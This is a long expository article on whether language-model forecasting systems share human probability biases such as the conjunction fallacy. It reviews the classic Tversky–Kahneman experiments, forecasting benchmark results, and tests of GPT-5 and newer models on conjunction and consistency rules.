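# Do language models used as forecasting assistants inherit human probability biases?

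## The human errors, and how a language model gives a probability

When people judge how likely something is, they depart from the rules of probability in consistent ways. They rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, give too little weight to how common a thing is, and move their estimates towards numbers they have just seen. Psychologists established these patterns in experiments during the 1970s and early 1980s, and have argued since then about how much they reveal. People now ask large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting very large amounts of it, for the probability of election results, price movements, wars and advances in AI. People wrote most of the text these models learned from, so the models may have picked up human errors along with human knowledge.

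### The original experiments

A conjunction error is giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone or B alone. P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), whether or not the two events are related, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictitious woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy, and was strongly concerned with social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

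Linda's description fits a feminist but not a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people answer such questions by judging resemblance, or "representativeness", so an outcome seems more probable the better it matches the description. When other participants ranked a longer list of statements about Linda, the average ranks for probability and for resemblance correlated at 0.98. The researchers then tried versions of the problem that should have made the mistake easier to see.

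| Version of the Linda problem | Participants | Share making the conjunction error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Same scale, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for an imagined $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
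| Nine-point scale, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

Knowledge of the subject matter helped less than knowledge of statistics. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital physicians short case histories with lists of symptoms to rank. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked an untypical symptom paired with a typical one above the untypical symptom alone. People made the same error in sports forecasts. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results for Björn Borg in a Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set.

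In the case closest to professional forecasting, the same two researchers questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. No forecaster contradicted himself, since each saw only one question, but the narrower event was rated more than three times as probable. People find a break in relations easier to imagine when an invasion supplies a reason for it.

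The second error is base-rate neglect. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the relevant group of cases, which forecasters call the reference class. People neglect it when they give it less weight than they should under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups of participants the same personality sketches. They told one group that the sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other the reverse. Participants then estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. Under Bayes' rule, the odds in the two groups should have differed by a factor of about 5.4, which is 70/30 divided by 30/70. The average answers were 50% and 55% respectively, so the odds differed by a factor of about 1.2.

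A medical problem gives the same lesson with all the numbers on the table. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer, and it is also positive for 9.6% of those without. A woman tests positive. Her probability of cancer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

or a little under 8%. David Eddy, a physician and mathematician, reported in 1982 from an informal survey with nearly these figures that about 95 doctors in 100 put the answer near 75%. They had taken the test's success rate among women with cancer as the answer and all but ignored the rarity of the disease.

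Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward an uninformative number seen beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. Participants watched it spin, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number where it stopped, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

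### What critics dispute

Critics dispute whether these answers show faulty reasoning or a poor choice of question, but few doubt that people gave them. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the most persistent critic. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) summarises his view that a rule of thumb which works well in ordinary surroundings produces errors in surroundings that do not suit it.

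Percentages may make probability problems harder to solve. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage rewrote problems like the mammography one in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as a person might encounter them. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer; 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. It is now much easier to see that 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. The new wording raised the share of correct solutions from 16% to 46%, though more than half were still wrong.

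Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer made a different objection to the Linda problem in 1999. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and "and" does not always mean that both conditions hold. Listeners also expect speakers to say only what is relevant, but Linda's life story is irrelevant if the question is strictly mathematical. Someone who chooses the feminist bank teller may therefore have sensibly understood the question in a non-mathematical sense. People make the error much less often when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description.

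Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated part of this. People may read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", but 60 of the 62 physicians who were asked directly said they had taken a symptom to be one among several, which rules out the parallel reading of the medical lists. In the tennis problem, 56 students marked which sequences of won and lost sets fitted each description, and nearly all of them read "and" in the standard way. A gambling task avoided the word "probable". Participants chose which of three sequences of die rolls to bet on. One sequence contained another, so the longer of these two could not be more likely to appear. Of those playing for a real $25, 65% still chose it.

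So money can shrink the error but does not reliably remove it. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) reran the Linda problem with a small payment for the correct answer and found an error rate well below the original 85%. The rate fell further when participants could discuss the problem with one or two others. The error is real despite these disputes, but its size depends heavily on wording, stakes and training, and the familiar 85% comes from one version of one problem. Anyone comparing people with a language model therefore has to specify which human figure they are using, since a model that errs half the time does better than the students in the table's first row but worse than the graduates in its last.

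### How a model arrives at a number

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model is trained only to make these predictions. Developers then use post-training, often with human or automated ratings of the model's answers, to turn it into a chat model that acts as an assistant. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

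The probability a language model states for an event is easy to confuse with the probability that the model generates that particular number. Suppose someone asks whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by June, and the model's answer ends in "35%". The model generates that number as text, and it may have had a 30% chance of picking "35", a 25% chance of picking "30" and a 20% chance of picking "40". None of these is the chance that the bill will pass. Running the same question again can produce a different number. A reasoning model's working also varies between runs, so one run may focus on the government's majority and the next on a similar bill that failed.

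The procedure does not ensure coherence, which means that a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability. If the user asks in one conversation whether parliament will pass the bill, and in another whether parliament will pass it and the president will sign it, the model produces each answer separately, so the second probability can be higher than the first. A model may have learned to avoid this error.

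Forecasting assistants combine a language model with other tools and steps. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the standard bots of Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each bot searches the internet for news, runs the same prompt, about 30 lines long, five times, and submits an aggregate of the five forecasts. The prompt contains instructions to write down how much time remains and what would happen if nothing changed, then to sketch one scenario for each outcome. It also includes the statement that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, which is advice for human forecasters.

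*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes two other systems, one simpler and one much more elaborate, that were entered in ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasts on real events. The company xAI gave its model the question, web search and a tool for running code, and averaged eight forecasts. The system from another company, Cassi, breaks the question into sub-questions, searches on each, filters the results by relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models and uses a further model to weigh their reasoning. If a prediction market has a price for the event, Cassi's system compares its forecast with that price and can revise the forecast if the two are far apart.

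Averaging several runs reduces random error but not a bias that all the runs share. If eight runs scatter around the right answer, their mean is closer to it than a typical run is, but if all eight are ten points too high, the mean is also ten points too high.

### How good the forecasts are

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 70%:

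- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives an average of 0.086 on 16 races for the company's superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. These averages provisionally count one undecided race as a Democratic win. A score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record would not be impressive. To compare people with machines, we therefore need to give them the same questions or adjust for difficulty.

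Metaculus gives the same questions to professional forecasters and to bots. In the summer 2026 round, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. A 20-point deficit means the bots' probability for the true outcome was about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals', and a 0.26-point deficit means it was about a quarter of one per cent lower. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points.

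Results look similar in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both the public and AI agents. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer contest in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since worked with an AI forecasting company.

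In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute accounts for the time difference with a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable each year. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that improve their forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasting, but its objection is fair.

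ForecastBench supplies market prices for half of its questions, so its top systems may be repeating those prices rather than forecasting. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entries going back to 2024 and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price in their prompt. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own plain models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned about 71. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the comparison between them and the machines is still valid, but much of a plain model's score on these questions comes from the market price.

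The Metaculus result is the better evidence, because the people and the forecasting systems answered the same questions in the same months. It supports the claim that by late 2026 the best forecasting systems roughly match teams of skilled people on ordinary questions about the near future. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general-purpose chat models about six months behind the specialised systems.

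None of this settles whether the systems make the errors described above. The analysts in Istanbul would have earned almost perfect Brier scores. The Soviet Union did not invade Poland in 1983 and the two powers did not suspend relations, so a forecast of 0.47% scores about 0.00002 and a forecast of 0.14% about 0.000002, even though the two forecasts together break a basic rule of probability. An average over many topics can also hide a fault in one of them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms, in which crowd forecasts generally matched the rate at which events occurred but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts can be well calibrated overall, so that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and still err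 in opposite directions on different kinds of question.

### What "inherit" could mean

A model that makes a conjunction error may have learned it from people. Human writing is full of vivid, detailed predictions, and human raters may prefer answers that tell a good story, so training on either could teach a model to treat more detailed scenarios as more likely. The bias is inherited in the strict sense only if the model's error matches the human error in kind and direction and comes from training on human text or human ratings.

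A model can also make the same error without learning it from people. Suppose the correct probability is 30% for an event and 28% for a narrower version of it. If the model's written answers vary around these values with a standard deviation of five points, it will give the narrower event the higher number in about 39% of pairs by chance alone. Some psychologists attribute part of the human error to this kind of noise. That makes the model's error more like the human one, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the model learned the error from people.

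A model may also make errors that have no counterpart in the human experiments. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, such as "If this party wins, how likely is a stock market crash?" The systems at the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and Alexander reports that they seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question is.

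The distinction affects how users can find and correct errors. Averaging repeated runs should reduce errors that come from random variation, but not a learned preference for good stories. Rewording a question in natural frequencies helps people, so it may also help a model that reasons as people do. Fifty years of research on human judgement may offer no remedy for an error peculiar to machines, and a user who checks only for familiar human errors will miss it.

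## Conjunction errors in test problems

The conjunction rule puts a ceiling on the probability of two things together:

P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Researchers test language models against the conjunction rule in two ways. In a choice problem, the model is asked which of two statements is more probable, and it makes a conjunction error if it picks the longer one. In a numerical problem, the model gives a probability for each statement, and researchers check whether the numbers obey the rule. A choice does not reveal the size of the mistake. A model that would put "bank teller" at 5% and "feminist bank teller" at 6% fails the Linda problem in the same way as one that would put them at 5% and 40%. A choice problem also places the two statements side by side, which makes it obvious to a model that has learned the rule that it applies. Researchers can hide the comparison by asking for each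 probability in a separate conversation.

With numerical estimates, researchers can also distinguish single from double conjunction errors. In a single error, the conjunction is rated more likely than only one of its parts, and in a double error, more likely than both. Suppose someone gives Linda a 10% chance of being a bank teller and an 80% chance of being a feminist. Giving her a 30% chance of being both would be a single error, and giving her an 85% chance would be a double error.

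### The first chatbots

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, failed the Linda problem as most people do. Later chatbots answered it correctly, but this is weak evidence that they avoid conjunction errors, because their training text contains many discussions of the problem.

Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, showed how much the Linda problem's familiar wording helped chatbots. In April 2024 they gave the two-option version to the free versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini, in 68 separate conversations each. ChatGPT chose correctly in 98.5% of them and Gemini in 92.6%. They then invented Mary, a 22-year-old science student who is a vegetarian, jogs and has three dogs, and asked whether she was more likely to be a waitress or a waitress active in the environmental cause. ChatGPT's share of correct answers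 fell to 42.6% and Gemini's to 58.8%. Nearly all the answers about Linda mentioned the conjunction rule or the conjunction fallacy, the usual name for the error, but none of the answers about Mary did.

Gemini did better on the Mary problem than its result suggests, because it clearly chose the wrong option in only about 9% of conversations. Another 32.4% of its answers were inconclusive, often because it called the two options equally probable. ChatGPT's score of 42.6% is higher than the 15% of Tversky and Kahneman's undergraduates who answered the two-option Linda problem correctly, but lower than the 64% of their graduate students who avoided the error on a rating scale.

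Gemini sometimes made the conjunction error even in answers that named it. When asked to rank eight statements about Linda, it mentioned the conjunction rule or fallacy in 42.6% of its answers, but correctly ranked "bank teller" above "feminist bank teller" in only 16.2%.

### GPT-5 and 553 matched voters

A more recent comparison uses numerical probabilities instead of choices, and a topic closer to forecasting. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) takes its human answers from a study by Huang and colleagues, who questioned 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant gave 78 probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, such as the chance that Trump would win Ohio, that Biden would win both Ohio and Missouri, and that Trump would win Nevada or Biden would win Georgia. Questions about single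 states came first.

Imannezhad and colleagues selected 553 of these people and ran one session with GPT-5 for each. The opening message gave the participant's age, gender, education and home state, then repeated the participants' instructions to give first impressions and to answer as if nobody yet knew the result. To roughly imitate human memory, the researchers let the model see only this message and the seven latest questions and answers. The sessions produced 43,134 probabilities.

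| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average departure from 100% when adding Trump's and Biden's chances in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

GPT-5 made about a third as many conjunction errors as people did, and almost all of its errors were single errors. Double errors made up roughly 22% of human conjunction judgements and about 0.1% of GPT-5's.

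GPT-5's estimates varied widely by state. On average it rated Trump's chances 84 points above Biden's in Montana and 39 points below them in Michigan. It therefore did not satisfy the rule by giving bland answers, such as 50% for every state and 25% for every pair. Its training data included the result of the 2020 election, which might have made the task easier. To check, the researchers ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates. The error rate fell further, to 12.9%, so knowledge of the 2020 result does not explain the low rate.

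The errors depended heavily on the choice of states but little on the demographic profiles. GPT-5's error rate, 18.8% on these questions, could therefore be very different on others.

The seven visible answers may also have helped GPT-5. The first block had only six questions, so when GPT-5 rated Biden's chances in Ohio, it could often see the answer it had just given for Trump and subtract it from 100. People had their earlier answers almost side by side, and their sums still missed 100% by 25 points on average. But GPT-5's near-perfect sums are weak evidence that its answers would add up to 100% if the questions were asked in separate conversations.

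Across the GPT-5 sessions, conjunction errors and errors on "A or B" rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues therefore think a single mechanism produces both kinds of error in GPT-5, and they compare it with an early quantum model of human judgement. That model uses the mathematics of quantum physics to describe how considering one event changes a person's view of the next, and it allows single errors but not double ones.

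Ordinary arithmetic may explain the correlation equally well. Correct probabilities satisfy

P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

If GPT-5's ratings for "A and B" and "A or B" added up to roughly the same total as its separate ratings for A and B, then rating "A and B" three points above the less likely part would mean rating "A or B" about three points below the more likely part. Every conjunction error would come with an error of about the same size on "A or B", whatever caused the first one. The nearly identical error rates of 18.8% and 18.7% fit this explanation. The researchers add that the correlation may be an artefact of how few errors GPT-5 made.

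### Asking separately and asking together

Forecasting systems often handle each question in its own conversation, so it matters whether models follow the rule when they cannot see the related question. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this as part of a larger study of bias. The main study, which covers anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions, and the pull of default options, is preregistered, meaning that Jhang published the hypotheses and planned analysis in October 2026, before collecting the main data.

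Jhang ran the experiments on six configurations, each a model with particular settings:

- GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic
- Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google, at a low reasoning setting
- the same Gemini model at a high reasoning setting
- gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download
- Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off

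The models had no web search or other tools. They answered each question in two formats, as a single number and as five weighted estimates that Jhang averaged. The preregistered plan allowed a test only where trial data suggested it would be informative. This left no tests for Qwen3-8B and none on conjunctions for gpt-oss-120b, so their results below are descriptive.

The conjunction experiment used 20 new character sketches modeled on the Linda problem and 15 pairs of everyday events. One sketch describes Tomasz, who is 34, hikes nearly every weekend with a camera and a field guide, and lists every bird species he sees. The models estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck (the unlikely statement), that he belongs to a birdwatching club (the fitting one), that both are true, and that at least one is true. In one condition, each question went in a separate call, so the model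 could not see the other questions or its answers to them. In the other, all four went in the same call.

For each sketch, Jhang subtracted the probability of the unlikely part from the probability of the conjunction. The conjunction rule requires a result of zero or less. The table shows the average result in percentage points over the 20 sketches, for answers that gave a single number.

| Configuration | Separate calls | One call | Difference |
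|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | +0.1 | −3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −1.1 | −4.5 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 | 15.8 |

In the first four configurations, using separate calls raised the estimated probability of the conjunction relative to that of its part by 2.3 to 3.4 points. The preregistered tests confirmed the direction of the effect in all four, but it was smaller than the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference of practical interest.

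These results don't show that the four configurations broke the rule more often in separate calls. Suppose a model gives the truck driver 10% in both conditions, and gives the truck-driving birdwatcher 6% in one call and 9% in separate calls. The conjunction has risen by three points and still obeys the rule. An average over 20 sketches cannot show how many of them broke the rule, and Jhang states that the test concerns the average, not the rate of violations. The experiment also changes two things at once, because putting the questions together both makes the rule visible and lets each answer influence the next.

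The last two rows show a different pattern. When each question was asked in a separate call, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B rated the conjunction well above its unlikely part on average, so they must have broken the conjunction rule on at least some sketches. When all the questions were in one call, both models rated the conjunction below its unlikely part on average. gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, so writing out its reasoning did not prevent the error when it could not see the related statement.

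A smaller test measured how often other recent models break the conjunction rule. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) mainly measures whether models overrate good outcomes, but it also includes 50 conjunction items. In English, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. Haiku's rate averaged 8.5% over ten languages and reached 15% in Chinese.

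Each of these percentages may rest on only about 20 comparisons, since all of them are multiples of five and one of the paper's tables describes the material as ten sets. If so, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The same five models also had higher error rates on another rule of probability. When Cho and Koshiyama strengthened the evidence for an outcome step by step, the models' probability estimates should have moved steadily in one direction, but they reversed direction in 28% to 33% of the English comparisons.

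### Random variation or a preference for good stories

Random variation alone breaks the conjunction rule more often when the two probabilities are close together. Suppose a model's answers centre on 10% for an event B and on 9% for "A and B", and vary from run to run with a standard deviation of three points. The difference between two independent answers then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (3 × √2), much larger than the one-point gap between the centres. If the variation follows a bell curve, the conjunction gets the higher probability in 41% of pairs. If the answers for "A and B" centred on 4% instead, this would happen in only 8% of pairs.

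Variation of this size is realistic. When Jhang repeated a subset of the conjunction questions, the typical standard deviation between runs was about two to three points for the first four configurations and five to seven for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B.

Narrow gaps are common in real questions too. GPT-5's answers imply that it gave Trump about a 91% chance in Missouri and 68% in Ohio. His party is stronger in Missouri, so if he wins Ohio he is very likely to win Missouri as well, and the probability that he wins both should be only slightly below 68%. A shift of a point or two between questions is enough to push the estimate for both states above the estimate for Ohio, and Imannezhad and colleagues counted an excess of any size as an error. Random variation of this kind would also explain why GPT-5 made almost no double errors, since the estimate for both states would have had to rise by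 more than 20 points to exceed Missouri's 91% as well.

Imannezhad and colleagues doubt this explanation because GPT-5's answers varied little and its probabilities for the two candidates added up almost perfectly. The objection has some merit, though GPT-5 could have made the probabilities add up because it could see the seven answers. Repeating each question many times in separate conversations would show how much of the 18.8% comes from variation.

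Repetition helps distinguish the two explanations because they predict opposite effects from averaging. The table below continues the example of 10% and 9%. Its last column adds a preference for good stories that raises the estimate for the conjunction by four points, to 13%.

| Runs averaged for each question | Errors from random variation alone | Errors with a four-point preference added |
|---|---|---|
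| 1 | 41% | 76% |
| 5 | 30% | 94% |
| 25 | 12% | over 99.9% |

Averaging a model's estimates over repeated runs makes conjunction errors rarer when they come from random variation, but almost universal when they come from a bias toward good stories, because it removes the variation that sometimes hid the bias. The error rate from single runs can't show whether the model has a mild bias or its estimates vary a lot.

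Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed from 2014 onwards that human judgement follows probability theory plus noise. On their account, people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting those in which the event happened, but they misread each case with some small probability d. If the event's true probability is p, the average estimate is

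(1 − 2d)p + d.

This noise pulls every estimate towards 50% rather than cancelling out, because a rare event has many more misses that could be miscounted as hits than hits as misses.

If the misreading rate d is the same for every question, the average estimate for a conjunction is no higher than the average for either part, and all the errors come from random variation around those averages. Such variation can make people rate the conjunction above a given part at most half the time, which is too rarely to explain the 85% error rate in the original Linda problem. Costello and Watts therefore assume that people misread cases more often when the event is complex. For example, suppose the true probability is 5% that Linda is a bank teller and 4.5% that she is a feminist bank teller, and d is 5% for the simple event and 10% for the conjunction. The average estimates are then 9.5% and 13.6%,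 so the conjunction is rated higher on average without any assumption that people prefer a good story.

In Jhang's results, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B rated conjunctions 10 to 13 points too high on average across 20 sketches. Variation that goes up as often as down cannot explain this, but a preference for fitting details can. So can extra noise on complex statements that pulls low probabilities towards 50%. The ratings improved when all the questions came in one call, but this does not show which explanation is right, because putting the questions together makes the conjunction rule visible, and applying that rule could correct either kind of error.

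Two further tests would help distinguish noise from a preference for good stories. The first uses likely events. If a conjunction has a true probability of 88%, extra noise pulls the model's estimate down towards 50%, which makes errors rarer, whereas a preference for good stories should still push the estimate up. The second test replaces the fitting detail with an equally probable one that adds nothing to the story. Tomasz almost certainly owns a kettle, so "drives a long-haul truck and owns a kettle" is nearly as probable as "drives a long-haul truck". Noise should produce about as many errors with the kettle as with an equally probable detail about birds, but a model that has learned to favour good stories should make more errors with the birds.

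## Whether a model's related forecasts fit together

Researchers who study conjunction errors deliberately ask a model related questions, but in ordinary use such questions often arrive separately. For example, one employee might ask a forecasting assistant whether a government will fall this year, and a colleague might later ask, in a new conversation, whether it will survive the year. If the assistant answers 50% and 60%, anyone who compares the answers can tell before the year ends that at least one is wrong, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

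Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared a model's answers with one another on questions whose correct answers weren't yet known. If forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. For example, they asked whether women would make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and separately whether they would make up half or less. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of such pairs, and the older GPT-3.5's was in 53%. Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the large contradictions the researchers examined.

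### Five checks and the cost of failing them

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks, each based on a rule of probability. These five show how it works:

- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- Consequence: P(A) ≤ P(B), if A cannot happen without B
- "And": max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))
- "Or": max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))
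- Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

The upper limit in the "and" check is the conjunction rule. The lower limit is less familiar. If A has a probability of 80% and B has a probability of 70%, then A fails to happen 20% of the time and B 30%. Those failures add up to at most 50% of cases, so A and B both happen at least 50% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues used money as a common unit to compare failures on different checks. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, and will buy or sell contracts on them for 50 and 60 cents. Each contract pays $1 if its outcome occurs. A bettor can sell the forecaster one of each for $1.10 in total. Exactly one will pay out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. Traders call a sure profit like this arbitrage, and philosophers call the set of bets a Dutch book.

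At fixed prices the bettor could repeat the trade for ever, so every contradiction would cost an unlimited amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore let the price move as the bettor trades. Moving a price from p to p′ earns the bettor ln(p′/p) dollars if the outcome occurs and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where a negative figure is a loss. In the example, the bettor does best by moving the event from 0.5 to 0.4495 and its negation from 0.6 to 0.5505, which makes the two add up to one:

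- the event happens: ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) ≈ −0.1065 + 0.1166 ≈ 0.01
- the event does not happen: ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6) ≈ 0.0962 − 0.0861 ≈ 0.01

The sure profit is about one cent either way. Paleka and colleagues used this case to set their threshold, counting a set of forecasts as a failure if it offered a profit of 0.01 or more. The measure penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. For example, forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total ten points away from one, but offer a profit of about 0.057.

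### What the models of 2024 did

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. All have long been superseded, so the failure rates are only of historical interest. Most configurations answered 5,000 sets of related questions, with each question asked separately. The questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles. All had been resolved by late August 2024, so the researchers could also calculate Brier scores.

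The table gives o1-mini's failure rate on the questions from forecasting sites. The other columns give the correlation, across all forecasters, between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A high positive number means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
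| Consequence | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "And" | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "Or" | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The low failure rate on "and" doesn't mean o1-mini was especially good at conjunctions. If the two parts have probabilities of 80% and 70%, any answer from 50% to 70% passes the check, whereas a negation check allows a miss of only about ten points in either direction.

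Consistency predicted accuracy well on some checks and hardly at all on others. Only the conditional check on questions from forecasting sites had a correlation above 0.9. With at most 15 forecasters compared, the weaker correlations could easily be due to chance. Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam did almost as well, at 0.55 and 0.38. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency did better than both, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the relationship exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

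The conditional check may have done best because passing it takes some view of how the two events are related. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the other four checks in the table but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the forecast that both events happen is 0.5.

If inconsistent forecasters tend to be inaccurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues built a patched version of GPT-4o-mini that used the consistent prices from the betting calculation as its forecasts. After four rounds of correction for negation, the failure rate on the negation check fell from 43% to 9%, but the rate on the "and" check rose from 20% to 65%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Patches based on paraphrases or on conditional evidence improved the score slightly, to between 0.171 and 0.176, though the researchers did not consider the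 gain reliable.

Fluri and colleagues had found the same problem with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both, its large negation errors fell from 11% to 3% of pairs, but large contradictions between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17%.

### Newer models, asked separately and together

Two experiments from autumn 2026 show that models newer than those of 2024 still give contradictory forecasts in separate conversations. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built 30 sets of related questions from ForecastBench questions, such as whether a forthcoming Spider-Man film would get at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the forecasts in most sets broke the rule being tested, for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5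 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, in one set out of 30. The test counts any set that a bettor could exploit, however small the profit, so many of the violations in separate chats may be small.

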